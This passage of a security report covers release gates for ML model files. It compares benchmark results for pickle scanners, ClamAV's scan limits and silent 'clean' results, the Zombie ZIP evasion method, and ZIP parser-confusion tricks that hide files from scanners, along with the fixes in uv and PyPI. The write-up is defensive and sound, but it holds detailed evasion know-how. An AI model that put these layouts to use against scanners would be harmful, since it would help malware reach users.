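Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, recall is the share of malicious files that the scanner catches, and F1 combines the two into one number between 0 and 1. Files without a verdict don't count toward any of these three scores. Lan and colleagues also calculate decision coverage over all 145 families, which gives slightly lower figures. The figures for the 135 labelled families are easier to compare with the accuracy scores.

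The table shows the results. The precision and F1 figures for ModelAudit and Fickling are calculated here from the published counts.

| | ModelScan | ModelAudit | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious families flagged | 22 | 70 | 60 |
| Malicious families without a verdict | 48 | 0 | 10 |
| Benign families called clean | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Benign families flagged | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| Benign families without a verdict | 20 | 0 | 15 |
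| Decision coverage | 49.6% | 100% | 81.5% |
| Precision | 100% | 53.8% | 54.5% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

ModelScan was right every time it gave a verdict, but it gave one for only 67 of the 135 labelled families. Its recall of 100% is based only on those 67. Of all 70 attacks, it caught 22, or 31%, and didn't finish scanning the other 48.

The other two scanners' scores also look better than they are. A program that called every file malicious without opening it would get an F1 of 0.68 on the labelled families, because slightly more than half of them are malicious. ModelAudit scored 0.70, which is barely higher. Fickling flagged every labelled family on which it gave a verdict, so within the formats it supports, it did exactly as well as that program would.

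It isn't clear why ModelScan left so many scans unfinished. It ended without a verdict on 78 families, including all ten malformed ones, but the limit of 60 seconds per file can explain only a few of these. Since 95% of its runs ended within 16.3 seconds, at most eight or nine can have reached the limit. ModelScan was also the slowest of the three, with a median of 14.3 seconds per file, compared with about one second for ModelAudit and 0.06 seconds for Fickling. The researchers did not record the processor or memory, so these times are useful only for comparing the scanners with each other.

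### What each gate would let through

Lan and colleagues tested scanners. A release gate also has a rule for what to do with each scan result. All the counts below can be derived from the tables in their paper, though most are not stated there.

| Gate | Malicious families passed (of 70) | Benign families passed (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan, fail-open | 48 | 65 |
| ModelScan, fail-closed | 0 | 45 |
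| ModelScan, then ModelAudit where ModelScan gives no verdict | 0 | 45 |
| ModelAudit alone | 0 | 5 |
| ModelScan and ModelAudit on every file, block if either flags it | 0 | 5 |
| Fickling, fail-open | 10 | 15 |
| Fickling, fail-closed | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows use the same scanner and scan results. The fail-open gate passes every harmless family and more than two thirds of the malicious ones. The fail-closed gate stops all the malicious families but also holds back 20 harmless ones. If a blocked file counts as flagged and a passed file as clean, F1 for the whole gate is 0.48 for the fail-open gate and 0.88 for the fail-closed one. Both are well below the 1.00 that ModelScan gets when the unfinished scans are left out.

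As a fallback for ModelScan's unfinished scans, ModelAudit gave the same result as blocking all 68 unresolved families. It flagged all 48 malicious families, but also all 20 harmless ones. Fickling also flagged all 48 malicious families. The researchers call these detections "recovery", but they warn against reading 48 out of 48 as proof that a second scanner resolves unfinished scans correctly. The fallback may still save a reviewer some time, since ModelAudit's report names the suspicious import and an unfinished scan may give the reviewer nothing to start from.

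When ModelAudit scans only the files that ModelScan couldn't resolve, 45 harmless families pass. That number drops to five when both scanners check every file and either can block it, because ModelAudit blocks 40 families that ModelScan had correctly marked clean. Adding Fickling as a third scanner changes nothing on this set of files, since it flagged no family that the other two had missed.

A gate needs a separate rule for the ten malformed pickles. ModelScan gave no verdict on them, while ModelAudit and Fickling finished and reported something other than malicious code. A gate that blocks a file only when the scanner reports malicious code would therefore pass all ten, whichever scanner it used. This is unsafe because ReversingLabs had already found broken pickles on the Hub that ran an attacker's code before loading failed.

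### How a gate finds out that a scan failed

Like Picklescan, both ModelScan and ModelAudit have a separate exit code for failed scans:

| Exit code | ModelScan | ModelAudit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Scan completed, nothing found | No security issues found |
| 1 | Scan completed, problems found | Warnings or critical issues found |
| 2 | Scan failed | Error or inconclusive scan |
| 3 | No supported files | – |
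| 4 | Wrong or incomplete options | – |

With either tool, a gate that passes a file only on exit code 0 will block the file when the scan fails. Promptfoo's sample script for automated pipelines stops on any code other than 0. It then prints that it found security issues, even if the scan only timed out, so a reader may look for malware that nobody has detected.

Promptfoo also advises teams to review findings with exit code 1, but says they need not block a deployment. This is understandable because ModelAudit flags many harmless files. But every malicious file that ModelAudit detects also produces exit code 1, so a team that follows this advice has to review the findings before the release.

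ModelScan returns exit code 3 when none of the files in a folder is in a supported format, but Protect AI lists no code for a folder in which ModelScan scanned some files and skipped others. The `--show-skipped` option prints the names of the skipped files. A gate can use that list or, more simply, scan each file on its own.

Developers can also call ModelScan from their own Python code. The example on the documentation page runs a scan and prints any issues, but never checks for errors. This is fine for a demonstration, but a release gate based on the example would fail open if it approved every file with no listed issues.

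### What the false positives mean

ModelAudit flagged 60 of 65 harmless families, and Fickling flagged 50. The review of the results traced all of these warnings to the files' custom objects, which Python rebuilds with the same kinds of instruction that an attacker uses to run code. Both scanners flag a file's ability to run code, even when the file is labeled harmless because it does nothing malicious with that ability.

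Whether such a warning is a mistake depends on the gate's policy. An organisation that wants only plain weights can reasonably block every pickle that contains custom objects, and for that purpose ModelAudit's warnings are correct. A company that publishes models with its own Python classes would have nearly every release blocked. Its staff would probably start approving blocked files out of habit, and the gate would then offer little protection.

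ModelAudit grades its findings by severity, so a team could block only on critical ones and send warnings to a reviewer. Lan and colleagues don't break down the 60 false positives by severity, so their results don't show how much this would help.

ModelAudit's developers report a very different figure. In *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit*, Chhabria describes several rounds of removing false positives on real models from Hugging Face, then a final run on 100 models that produced none. The difference is probably partly due to the files tested. The developers had already tuned ModelAudit on real public models, and the final run was a regression run, which mainly checks that earlier fixes still hold, whereas the benchmark's custom objects were new to the tool.

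The two teams also seem to define "false positive" differently. Chhabria lists a Tagalog language model among ModelAudit's successes because its pickle loads classes and stored data in a way that attackers also use, but doesn't point to anything harmful that the file does. Under the benchmark's rules, a warning about such a file would count as a false positive unless someone showed that the file was malicious.

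### How far the results carry over

The benchmark covers only pickle and PyTorch files, not other common model formats such as GGUF, safetensors and ONNX. It tested one version of each scanner: ModelScan 0.8.6, ModelAudit 0.2.52 and Fickling 0.1.12. Protect AI has since released ModelScan 0.8.8, which may behave differently.

The files are synthetic, so the percentages depend on which ones the researchers chose to make. If many of the 48 unresolved malicious families share one feature that ModelScan can't handle, a single fix could raise its coverage a lot. A different mix of files could also have lowered its coverage.

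More than half of the labelled families in the benchmark are also malicious, whereas attacks are rare in practice. If one file in a thousand were malicious and the scanners behaved as they did in the benchmark, a fail-closed ModelScan gate would block about 307 harmless files for each malicious one it stopped, and a ModelAudit gate would block about 922.

No attacker adapted to the scanners in this test either. An attacker who knew which pickles ModelScan can't finish scanning would send only those, and a fail-open gate would pass them all, so its result of 48 malicious files passed out of 70 is too favourable. The fail-closed gate passed none of the 70, but that result depends on ModelScan never marking a malicious file as clean. ModelScan made no such errors here, but in the PickleBall comparison it failed to stop 9 of 84 malicious models.

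The researchers gave five malicious pickles misleading extensions, such as `.txt` or `.py`, or no extension, and none of the three scanners changed its decision. In 2025, a wrong extension had been enough to make Picklescan fail. Fifteen comparisons are too few to rule out such a flaw in these tools, and the researchers did not alter the archives or the pickles themselves.

### Missing verdicts on real models

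A study of real files gives a better idea of the drawbacks of a fail-closed gate. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Only 9.3% contained pickles. Kellas and colleagues had found pickles in 44.9% of popular repositories in 2025, but their sample included older repositories, so at least part of the drop reflects new models moving to other formats.

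The researchers then looked up the result of the Hub's own pickle scan for each of the 9,544 pickle-based model files:

| Result on the Hub | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 61.2% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 31.4% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |
| No valid result | 685 | 7.2% |

Decision coverage was therefore at most 92.8%, and considerably lower if "caution" doesn't count as a definite verdict. The researchers inspected the 685 files without a result and the 21 "unsafe" ones by hand and found nothing malicious. A gate that blocked both groups would have stopped 706 harmless files, or 7.4% of the total, and no attacks. These false alarms matter, but the rate is much lower than the 31% of harmless families that the fail-closed ModelScan gate blocks in the benchmark. The sample also came from a year's worth of popular models, where attacks are presumably rarer than among obscure uploads.

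Another 580 files had no valid scan result and an extension that suggested pickle, but they did not need pickle. A gate that relies on the extension would block these files for lack of a pickle scan. It can avoid this by determining the format from the contents.

The researchers also ran three scanners on the 685 files that had no result on the Hub:

| Scanner | Files scanned successfully | Harmless files flagged, of those scanned |
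|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.5% | 0% |
| Picklescan | 98.4% | 22.8% |
| Fickling | 99.6% | 99.4% |

This is the same pattern as in the benchmark. ModelScan raised no false alarms but left almost a third of the files unscanned, while Fickling scanned and flagged nearly everything. Qin and colleagues trace Fickling's false alarms to its default list of approved imports, which contains only a few of Python's built-in functions and types, whereas most models need something from a machine-learning library. Trail of Bits' separate list for machine-learning models is longer. Qin and colleagues did not test ModelAudit, so their figures can't settle the disagreement about its false positives.

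Picklescan's 98.4% is surprising because the Hub also uses Picklescan. The open-source scanner can read most of these files, so an unreadable format can't explain why their results are missing. When a result is missing, a fail-closed gate could run the scanner itself before blocking anything, and it would get a definite answer for most of the files.

All three scanners flagged every one of the 21 harmless files that the Hub had marked "unsafe". Most of these were YOLO models that use `getattr`, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name. YOLO needs `getattr` to rebuild a model, but an attacker can also use it to reach a dangerous function, and the name `getattr` alone doesn't show which is happening.

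Qin and colleagues therefore built a scanner, DITTO, that examines how a pickle uses each import. It steps through the pickle's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, recording what each would have done and with which arguments. It then discards the routine steps and uses a large language model to classify whether the rest look like ordinary model loading. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, DITTO scanned every file and flagged all the malicious models and 0.7% of the harmless ones. Its F1 score was 0.97, against 0.78 for the best of the three older scanners.

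These are the developers' own results on a collection they put together. An attacker can also influence what the language model reads, since the arguments come from the pickle. The language model can mark a single action as "uncertain", but it has to rate the whole file "likely benign" or "likely malicious", with no option for "incomplete". A fail-closed gate built on DITTO would have to check the individual actions and block any file with an uncertain one.

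## Antivirus scanning of archives that are encrypted, oversized or malformed

Pickle scanners check only model files, so a gate usually relies on a general antivirus scanner for the programs, scripts and documents in a release. Hugging Face runs every file through ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that Cisco maintains. Antivirus programs mostly search for signatures, patterns of bytes known from earlier malware. Compression and encryption change the bytes, so the scanner has to unpack an archive before it can recognise malware inside.

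Picklescan returned an error when it couldn't read a file, but an antivirus program may stop scanning early and return the same result as for a clean file. A release check that passes only "clean" files will pass the incompletely scanned file, even though its builders meant it to fail closed.

### What stops a scanner, and what it can still learn

A scanner can't read the contents of an encrypted archive without the password. In an ordinary encrypted ZIP, the filenames and sizes stay readable, so the scanner can still identify, say, a 3 MB Windows program inside. The 7z and RAR formats can hide the names as well, but the scanner can still detect that the archive is encrypted, which is enough for a gate to block it.

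Nested archives take time to open, and an attacker can add another layer with almost no effort, so scanners stop at a certain depth. The scanner has identified the type and size of the last archive it reached but has not examined its contents.

Scanners also limit the size of the files they check. They can still identify an oversized file's format from its first bytes and compute its hash, which is enough to recognise an exact copy of known malware. Attackers exploit this limit. Mertens's *A 'Zip Bomb' to Bypass Security Controls & Sandboxes* describes a sample of BitRAT, a program for controlling someone else's computer, that its makers had inflated to an enormous size. Security tools often skip such files to save time, or run out of time while analysing them.

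A decompression bomb is a small archive meant to fill the scanner's disk or memory by expanding to a huge size. Deflate, the usual compression method in ZIP files, can shrink a long run of identical bytes about a thousandfold, so a 10 MB archive can hold 10 GB of zeros, and nesting archives multiplies the effect. An attacker can falsify the unpacked size recorded in the archive, so a well-designed scanner counts the bytes as it extracts them and stops at a limit. Reaching that limit shows that the archive expands abnormally, which is a good reason to reject it. PyPI's upload checks include a limit of this kind.

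The last two obstacles are unsupported compression methods and damage. The ZIP format allows many compression methods, and few programs support them all. A scanner that doesn't support one can still read the filenames and report which method was used. How much of a damaged archive it can read depends on where the damage is. If the central directory is broken, the local headers may still be readable, and damage to one file's contents usually leaves the other files intact.

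### ClamAV's limits and the alerts that are off by default

ClamAV runs either as a background service or as a command-line program. The manual pages for the two, ClamAV's *clamd.conf* and ClamAV's *clamscan*, give the same main limits:

| Limit | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a single file | 100 MB | 2 GB |
| Total data scanned for one input file | 400 MB | – |
| Levels of nesting | 17 | 100 |
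| Files inside one archive | 10,000 | – |
| Scan time | 120 seconds | – |

The second limit is easier to reach than it looks, because ClamAV counts the archive itself as well as everything it unpacks. For example, if a wheel contains a 90 MB PyTorch checkpoint and neither is compressed much, ClamAV counts about 90 MB each for the wheel, the checkpoint and the checkpoint's contents, for a total of 270 MB. Two more layers of packaging would bring the total to 450 MB, which is over the limit, although no single file is larger than 90 MB.

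By default, ClamAV raises no alert when a file exceeds a limit. Open Build Service's *clamav-document-maxsize.patch*, a note that Linux packagers added to the manual, warns that the scan stops at the limit and that ClamAV marks the file as "OK". Mariš (2016) pointed out in *clamav*, a bug report to Red Hat, that the command-line program returned exit code 0 in this situation, as it did after a completed scan. An attacker could therefore put malicious code in a very large file to hide it from any application that relied on the exit code.

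Two settings turn most of these silent results into alerts:

```
AlertExceedsMax   yes
AlertEncrypted    yes
```

ClamAV's `AlertExceedsMax` option reports a file that exceeds a scan limit as a virus finding whose name begins with `Heuristics.Limits.Exceeded`. Its `AlertEncrypted` option also reports encrypted archives and documents as virus findings. A gate that blocks on any virus finding will block these files, but it should log the finding's name so that nobody mistakes an exceeded limit or encryption for malware.

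Even with these settings, ClamAV has no alert for a broken archive. It has separate alerts for broken programs and images, which are also off by default. It will also scan with an outdated list of signatures unless the administrator sets a maximum age for the list, after which it returns an error.

ClamAV may still scan part of an archive that triggers an alert about a limit. Valerie Snyder, a ClamAV developer, wrote in December 2025 that she believed the program skips a file that would exceed the total limit and goes on to scan any smaller ones that still fit. The gate can't determine from the alert alone how much went unscanned.

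If a legitimate file exceeds a scan limit and triggers an alert, its owner can raise the limit and scan it again. *Local virus scanning with ClamAV*, a guide for developers of the British government's website GOV.UK, gives the example of a PDF that contained too many embedded files. The developers raised the limit on the number of files until the alert went away, and the sample command in the guide allows 35,000. Raising the limit is better than overriding the alert because it lets the scan finish.

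ClamAV warns against setting the limits too high, because they protect the scanning machine. According to the release notes from ClamAV (2026), version 1.5.0 miscounted the files in some ZIP archives and raised false alerts about the limit, a bug the developers fixed nine days later. Until then, a fail-closed gate with the alert switched on would have blocked harmless archives.

Other bugs helped attackers. In July 2026 the developers fixed a flaw in which a malformed archive in the ALZ format could crash the scanner or make it skip its usual handling of limits. Another flaw, in versions going back to 2009, let an InstallShield archive (a type of Windows installer) write far more temporary data than the limit allowed and fill the disk. One such file could hold up everyone else's releases at a fail-closed gate, so it makes sense to run each scan in a separate environment with its own disk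 quota.

### One product, different answers

Cloudflare Gateway and Cisco Secure Access both scan files that an organisation's staff download from the web. Like a release gate, each must either allow or block files that it can't scan.

Cloudflare's *AV scanning* lists the files that Gateway cannot scan. Administrators can set Gateway to fail open or fail closed on these files. Cisco's *Antivirus Scanner* describes fixed rules for most cases. The table compares both with ClamAV's default settings.

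| Condition | ClamAV, default settings | Cloudflare Gateway | Cisco Secure Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large file | Over 100 MB: not scanned, no alert | Over 15 MB: administrator's choice | Only the first 50 MB scanned |
| Deep nesting | Over 17 levels: no alert | Over 3 levels: administrator's choice | Over 16 levels: blocked |
| Many files in an archive | Over 10,000: no alert | Over 300: administrator's choice | No rule given |
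| Password-protected archive | No alert | Administrator's choice | Can be blocked |
| Corrupt file | No alert for archives | No rule given | Blocked |

Cisco Secure Access fails closed on scan errors, corruption and deep nesting, but fails open on size. Users receive files larger than 50 MB even though the scanner has not examined all of each file. Cisco's wording is somewhat unclear about whether the rest is scanned. According to one passage, scanning continues in the background during the download, but according to another, nothing beyond 50 MB is scanned.

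Cloudflare's setting looks more consistent, but it applies only to files on the non-scannable list. Gateway also doesn't scan files it identifies as images, video or audio. These aren't on the list, so Gateway may not block them even when an administrator chooses to fail closed.

The same split can arise when an application calls a separate scanner. In the forum thread *Antivirus for files scan issues*, a user of the file-sharing program Nextcloud posted settings that block uploads when ClamAV is unreachable but let through files that it can't scan. Someone who tested these settings only by switching off ClamAV might conclude that the system always fails closed.

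Orchard Core's *Antivirus (OrchardCore.Antivirus)* describes a stricter check. Orchard Core, a system for building websites, rejects an upload if ClamAV finds malware, is unreachable, times out or sends a garbled reply. But with its default settings, ClamAV reports that it found nothing in a password-protected archive, so the website accepts the file. The administrator has to change ClamAV's settings to make the check fail closed for these archives.

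What happens to an oversized file can also depend on how the application passes it to ClamAV. If the application streams the data over a connection, ClamAV closes the session once the data exceeds 100 MB, and the application can treat that as an error. But if the application gives ClamAV the path to the same file on disk, ClamAV skips the file without an alert.

### Zombie ZIP

In March 2026, a method called Zombie ZIP drew attention to a failure that none of these settings addresses. Each file in a ZIP archive has a field for its compression method. In a Zombie ZIP, this field is set to "uncompressed" even though the contents are compressed. An antivirus engine that relies on the field searches the compressed bytes as if they were the original file. Compression has changed the patterns the engine looks for, so it finds no signature and finishes normally.

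The primary advisory is CERT/CC's *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026). CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of security flaws, does not say how many engines were tested or how many failed. TechSpot's *New Zombie ZIP attack can evade most antivirus* cites a claim by the method's creators that about 98% of the engines on VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many scanners, failed to detect it. Malwarebytes' *Zombie ZIP method can fool antivirus during the first scan* (2026) reports that around 60 of 63 engines missed it about a week after the disclosure. Malwarebytes, which sells antivirus software, adds that its own products detected the files.

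CERT/CC notified 29 vendors in January, and its advisory contains a reply from only one, Cisco. Cisco confirmed that ClamAV cannot scan this type of file, but called the report a "hardening suggestion" that it would consider for future releases. ClamAV's release notes up to 18 November 2026 list no fix.

The main objection is that an attacker needs a program already running on the victim's machine to use such a file, because only a loader written for the purpose can extract its contents. CERT/CC's tests showed that the unpacking tools built into Windows and Linux could not open it, as CERT/CC had first believed they could, and that common programs such as 7-Zip stop with an error. NVD's *CVE-2026-0866 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the identifier as rejected on 18 March. Six days later, CERT/CC revised its advisory and described the method as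 obfuscation, not a vulnerability. Malwarebytes adds that antivirus software can still detect the loader, as well as known malware once the loader has unpacked it.

The researcher's argument, which Malwarebytes quotes, is that "security controls assert 'no malware present' while malware is present". Detecting the loader may also be hard. Tom's Hardware's *Zombie ZIP vulnerability lets compressed malware leisurely stroll past 95 percent* argues that many ordinary programs, including games, load compressed data, so an antivirus program that flagged every such loader would raise a huge number of false alarms.

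CERT/CC's decision seems right for someone who receives a ZIP file by email and tries to open it, because nothing will happen. The objection is weaker for software releases. A Python package contains code meant to run on the user's machine, so the loader and the hidden file could arrive in the same package. None of these accounts describes such an attack, but the designers of a gate that scans packages can't assume that only standard tools will open the files inside.

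Some malware analysts compare the Zombie ZIP to a password-protected ZIP, whose contents a scanner can't read either. The comparison is fair in that both attacks require an extra step on the victim's side. But a scanner can recognise an encrypted archive and report it, whereas the engines that missed the Zombie ZIP did not detect that they had failed. A fail-closed gate that relied on them would therefore have received the verdict "clean" and passed the file.

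The gate can close this gap with its own check. Stevens (2026), in *Analyzing "Zombie Zip" Files (CVE-2026-0866)*, examined a sample containing a harmless test file. The archive declared its contents uncompressed but listed a packed size of 70 bytes and an unpacked size of 68 bytes. These sizes should be equal for an uncompressed file, so a scanner could have detected the contradiction without unpacking the archive.

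A more general check is to unpack every archive with a standard tool and block it if the tool reports an error. CERT/CC lists Python's ZIP module among the tools that fail on these files, so a gate written in Python needs no additional software. The check would also block the Jina AI model with the bad checksum, and somebody would then have to review it. Blocking Zombie ZIPs would hardly affect legitimate publishers, who have no reason to release an archive that their users can't open. The ordinary tools all fail to open a Zombie ZIP, unlike the archives PyPI checks for, which common programs read differently.

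### How much of a 20 GB model gets scanned

The size limits suit email attachments and office documents. Model weights often run to many gigabytes. For a single 20 GB file, counting 1,000 MB to the gigabyte, the limits work out as follows:

| Scanner | Size limit | Limit as a share of 20 GB | Documented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Gateway | 15 MB | 0.075% | Not scanned |
| Cisco Secure Access | 50 MB | 0.25% | At most the first 50 MB scanned |
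| ClamAV, default | 100 MB | 0.5% | Not scanned |
| ClamAV, highest setting | 2 GB | 10% | Not scanned |

Even at its highest size limit, ClamAV leaves at least 90% of the file unread. Administrators can't raise that limit above 2 GB because it is part of ClamAV's design. Removing it would not be enough either, because ClamAV would have to read about 167 MB per second to finish within its default time limit of two minutes.

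It isn't clear how the Hub scans files larger than ClamAV's 2 GB limit. In *ClamAV*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a developer who had hit this limit asked how the company scans larger models. Cisco has announced that its Foundation AI team will scan every public file on Hugging Face with an updated ClamAV engine, which may have different limits from the standard version. Until those limits are known, a user can't take an "ok" badge on a 20 GB file as evidence that a scanner read all of it.

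Malware can run from deep inside a PyTorch checkpoint, because PyTorch can load the pickle from anywhere in the file. Some virus checkers used to read only the start of a file on the grounds that malware deeper in it could not run, as Andrew Aitchison recalled on ClamAV's mailing list in 2023 in reply to a question about the limit. A scanner that stops after 50 MB also never reaches the central directory at the end of a larger checkpoint.

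Weights need a scanner that can parse their format, because switching on ClamAV's limit alert would make a fail-closed gate block every weights file over 100 MB. For a checkpoint, such a scanner can use the central directory to find the pickle and read only that, which is usually a tiny part of the 20 GB. The rest should be plain numbers, and the scanner can confirm that every other entry in the archive is one the format allows. The gate can then use the antivirus program for the smaller files in the release, with both alerts switched on.

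## PyPI's upload checks: rejecting archives that two programs would read differently

In August 2025 Astral fixed a flaw in its installer, uv, that let an attacker build a wheel from which uv would install files that a scanner had never seen. Both programs would read the wheel to the end without an error, so the scanner would have nothing to flag, whereas it might flag an encrypted archive or a broken pickle. PyPI responded by refusing such wheels at upload, whether or not they contain anything harmful.

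### One wheel, two sets of files

The flaw, CVE-2025-54368, affected uv up to version 0.8.5. To save time, uv read wheels from the front while they were still downloading, and made little use of the central directory. Most other Python tools, including the standard installer, pip, behave like Python's `zipfile` module, which unpacks only the files listed in the central directory.

Here is a small wheel that takes advantage of the difference, with its metadata files left out:

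```
local header   demo/__init__.py
contents of    demo/__init__.py    harmless
local header   demo/extra.py
contents of    demo/extra.py       harmful
central directory
    demo/__init__.py
end record
```

Python runs `__init__.py` whenever a program imports the package. Suppose this file tries to import `extra.py` and carries on if it isn't there. Many packages load optional parts this way, so a reviewer would have little reason to object.

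| Program | What it goes by | Files it gets |
|---|---|---|
| pip, or a scanner that uses `zipfile` | Central directory | `__init__.py` |
| uv up to 0.8.5 | Local headers | `__init__.py` and `extra.py` |
| uv from 0.8.6 | Both, compared | None, because it stops with an error |

An attacker could also target pip's users, for instance by storing two versions of one file in the archive and listing the harmful one in the central directory. Neither a hash of the whole archive nor an attestation (a signed statement about the archive, such as who built it) would reveal the difference.

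It isn't clear whether the example breaks the rules of the ZIP format. Astral reads the specification as forbidding a local header without an entry in the central directory, but Larson describes this arrangement as how ZIP deletes a file.

uv and `zipfile` also disagreed about archives with two central directories. The end record gives the central directory's position as a number of bytes, but the specification doesn't make clear where to count from. An attacker can exploit this by joining two archives, A and B, with the same layout:

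```
bytes    0-399     files of A
bytes  400-499     central directory of A
bytes  500-521     end record of A
bytes  522-921     files of B
bytes  922-1021    central directory of B
bytes 1022-1043    end record of B: directory at 400, 100 bytes long
```

A program that counts from the start of the file goes to byte 400 and finds A's directory. `zipfile` works backwards from the last end record, steps back 100 bytes and finds B's. Working backwards helps when developers attach a ZIP archive to the end of a program, as in a self-extracting archive, because the positions in the archive then don't count the program's own bytes.

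Astral, PyPI and Python's security team found no sign that anyone had used either trick through PyPI.

### What uv checks now, and how to switch it off

Since version 0.8.6, uv has compared the local headers with the central directory in both directions and refused any archive where they differ. It also reads to the end of the file to check that no second archive follows the first. Because it still unpacks during the download, it finds a mismatch only after writing files to disk. This is acceptable for a wheel because unpacking one, unlike loading a pickle, doesn't run its code.

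Marsh's (2025) patch for uv, *Harden ZIP streaming to reject repeated entries and other malformed ZIP files*, lists nine conditions for refusing an archive. These include missing entries, trailing data, a wrong position for the central directory, and checksums, packed sizes or unpacked sizes that differ between the two sets of records. The patch still allows two copies of the same file if their contents are identical, because it doesn't matter which one a program picks.

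The patch also removed a small fail-open rule. A program that writes an archive in one pass doesn't know a file's checksum (CRC) when it writes the local header, so it can put zero there and add the real value in a record after the contents. uv used to treat any checksum of zero as missing, and it logged a mismatch only as a warning that users don't see by default. It now accepts the zero only if the header indicates that a later record exists, and it checks that record. The old rule mattered more for damaged files than for attacks, because a CRC can't stop attacks.

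Users who run into trouble can turn off uv's validation by setting `UV_INSECURE_NO_ZIP_VALIDATION=1`, though the patched code still refuses two copies of a file with different contents. The name makes the risk clear, but the setting applies to every package that uv installs while it is on. Someone who needs it for one broken package from a company server could easily leave it in a build script for years. An override for a single file with a known hash would be much safer.

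### Fifty ZIP readers compared

uv was not unusual. You, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My ZIP isn't your ZIP*, compared 50 ZIP parsers, the parts of programs that read the format, from 19 programming languages. They built a tool called ZipDiff, which generates odd ZIP files, gives each one to all 50 parsers and compares the folders that come out. This technique, differential fuzzing, doesn't require anyone to define the correct result, which is useful for a format whose specification often fails to do so. It can't find a mistake that all the parsers share. For a release gate this matters less, because the scanner and the installer would then still see the same files.

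Almost all of the 1,225 possible pairs of the 50 parsers disagreed on some kind of file. The researchers sorted the causes into 14 types of ambiguity, ten of them new, in three categories. An attacker who knows which scanner and installer a target uses can therefore probably find a file that the two read differently. The result doesn't show that ordinary archives are unreliable, because the tool looks for files that cause trouble.

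Yufan You and colleagues demonstrated this in five real settings. They got files past secure email gateways, showed false content in office documents and impersonated extensions for the code editor VS Code. They also altered signed JAR files (Java's counterpart to wheels) inside other archives, and Spring Boot, a widely used Java framework, still accepted the signatures. Gmail, Coremail and Zoho paid them for their reports. The projects behind the programming language Go, the office suite LibreOffice and Spring Boot each issued a CVE.

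Testing thoroughly for differences between parsers takes a lot of computing. The instructions for *ZipDiff* recommend at least 128 GB of memory, and repeating the paper's comparison of three versions of the fuzzer takes 15 days. A repository could hardly run every upload through all 50 parsers, but running it through two would take little computing.

According to Larson, the parser with the fewest disagreements was `ronomon/zip`, whose developers designed it to reject many of the features that cause them. A parser that refuses an ambiguous archive extracts nothing that could contradict another program's reading, though it also can't open every valid ZIP file. That would be a serious defect in a general archive tool, whose users need to open whatever people send them, but a package repository can ask the publisher to rebuild the wheel.

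### The five rules of August 2025

PyPI took the same approach. PyPI's *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* announced five rules for uploaded wheels and other ZIP files:

| PyPI rejects an archive with | What an attacker could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Invalid records or framing | Make programs disagree about where one record ends and the next begins |
| Duplicate filenames | Store two versions of a file, so that one program keeps the first and another the last |
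| Local headers that don't match the central directory | Hide a file, like `extra.py` in the example |
| Trailing data, or more than one end record | Join two archives, like A and B |
| A wrong position in the end record locator | Send some programs to a different end record |

The locator in the last row belongs to ZIP64, an extension for archives too large for the original format. The locator gives the position of a second end record with room for bigger numbers. PyPI recommends Python's `zipfile` to other developers as an example of a reader that consults the central directory properly, but `zipfile` didn't check the position given by the locator until its developers fixed that flaw, CVE-2025-8291.

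These five rules provide some assurance that a scanner's result for a wheel applies to the files the user will get. PyPI doesn't need to know which installer the user has or decide which reading of an ambiguous archive is right. The rules don't detect malware, so a well-formed wheel full of malicious code passes all of them.

PyPI already had a limit on compression, which Larson puts at 50 to 1, so a 10 MB wheel may unpack to at most 500 MB. The limit is generous because some legitimate packages contain data that compresses very well. A ZIP bomb can far exceed it by listing the same stored contents repeatedly in the central directory, and Larson mentions 10 MB archives that unpack to hundreds of terabytes.

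A ZIP bomb can make an installation fail or, at worst, leave a machine that someone has to restore, but in a repository it can interrupt the service for everyone. Larson therefore advises repositories not to unpack whole archives if they can avoid it, since most of the checks they need don't require it.

### RECORD, the manifest that installers don't check

The attack on uv would have been much harder if installers had followed the wheel specification. Installation is supposed to fail if any file in the archive, apart from RECORD and its signatures, isn't listed in RECORD with the correct hash. Most installers instead unpack everything and then amend the installed copy of RECORD so they can uninstall the package later.

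In the example, if RECORD omits `extra.py`, an installer that follows the specification stops when it finds the file. If RECORD lists it, a scanner that compares RECORD with the central directory detects that the file is missing from the directory. Because RECORD can't contain its own hash, the attacker could try packing two different copies of it, one for each program. PyPI's rule against duplicate filenames prevents this, so the two kinds of check work best together.

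PyPI explains that no single installer can enforce the specification without breaking existing projects. People also disagree about whether enforcement would be worthwhile. In February 2026, pip contributor Ashutosh0x proposed in *Verify wheel RECORD file hashes during installation (PEP 427)* that pip check each unpacked file against RECORD, which users had requested since 2017. A pip maintainer replied that this wasn't a security issue, because anyone who can alter a wheel can also alter its RECORD. The maintainer also worried about speed and pointed out that the proposed code skipped any hash that didn't use SHA-256. In a security check, that would have been a fail-open gap. The maintainer expected pip to reject the proposal.

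The objection is correct when someone tampers with a wheel on its way to the user. It is weaker when an attacker who wrote RECORD exploits a disagreement between parsers, because the check makes both programs use the same list of files. PyPI now rejects most archives that could exploit such a disagreement, so the check would add less for packages from PyPI than for packages from elsewhere.

PyPI enforced the ZIP rules at once but began with email warnings for wheels that didn't match their RECORD, because Larson describes a mismatch as less a security problem than a failure to follow a standard. It planned to start rejecting newly uploaded wheels with mismatches on 1 February 2026, after six months of warnings.

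It is unclear whether the rejections started on that date. PyPI's current documentation for publishers, *Archive Formats*, lists seven reasons PyPI may refuse a wheel, and none of them mentions RECORD. The page covers only some of the rules, so the omission doesn't prove that PyPI postponed or dropped this one. Until PyPI confirms that it enforces the rule, anyone who depends on the RECORD check should run it themselves, which only requires comparing the wheel's files with those listed in RECORD and verifying their hashes. PyPI's announcement doesn't specify whether PyPI's check recomputes the hashes or only compares the file names.

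### How many packages the rules affected

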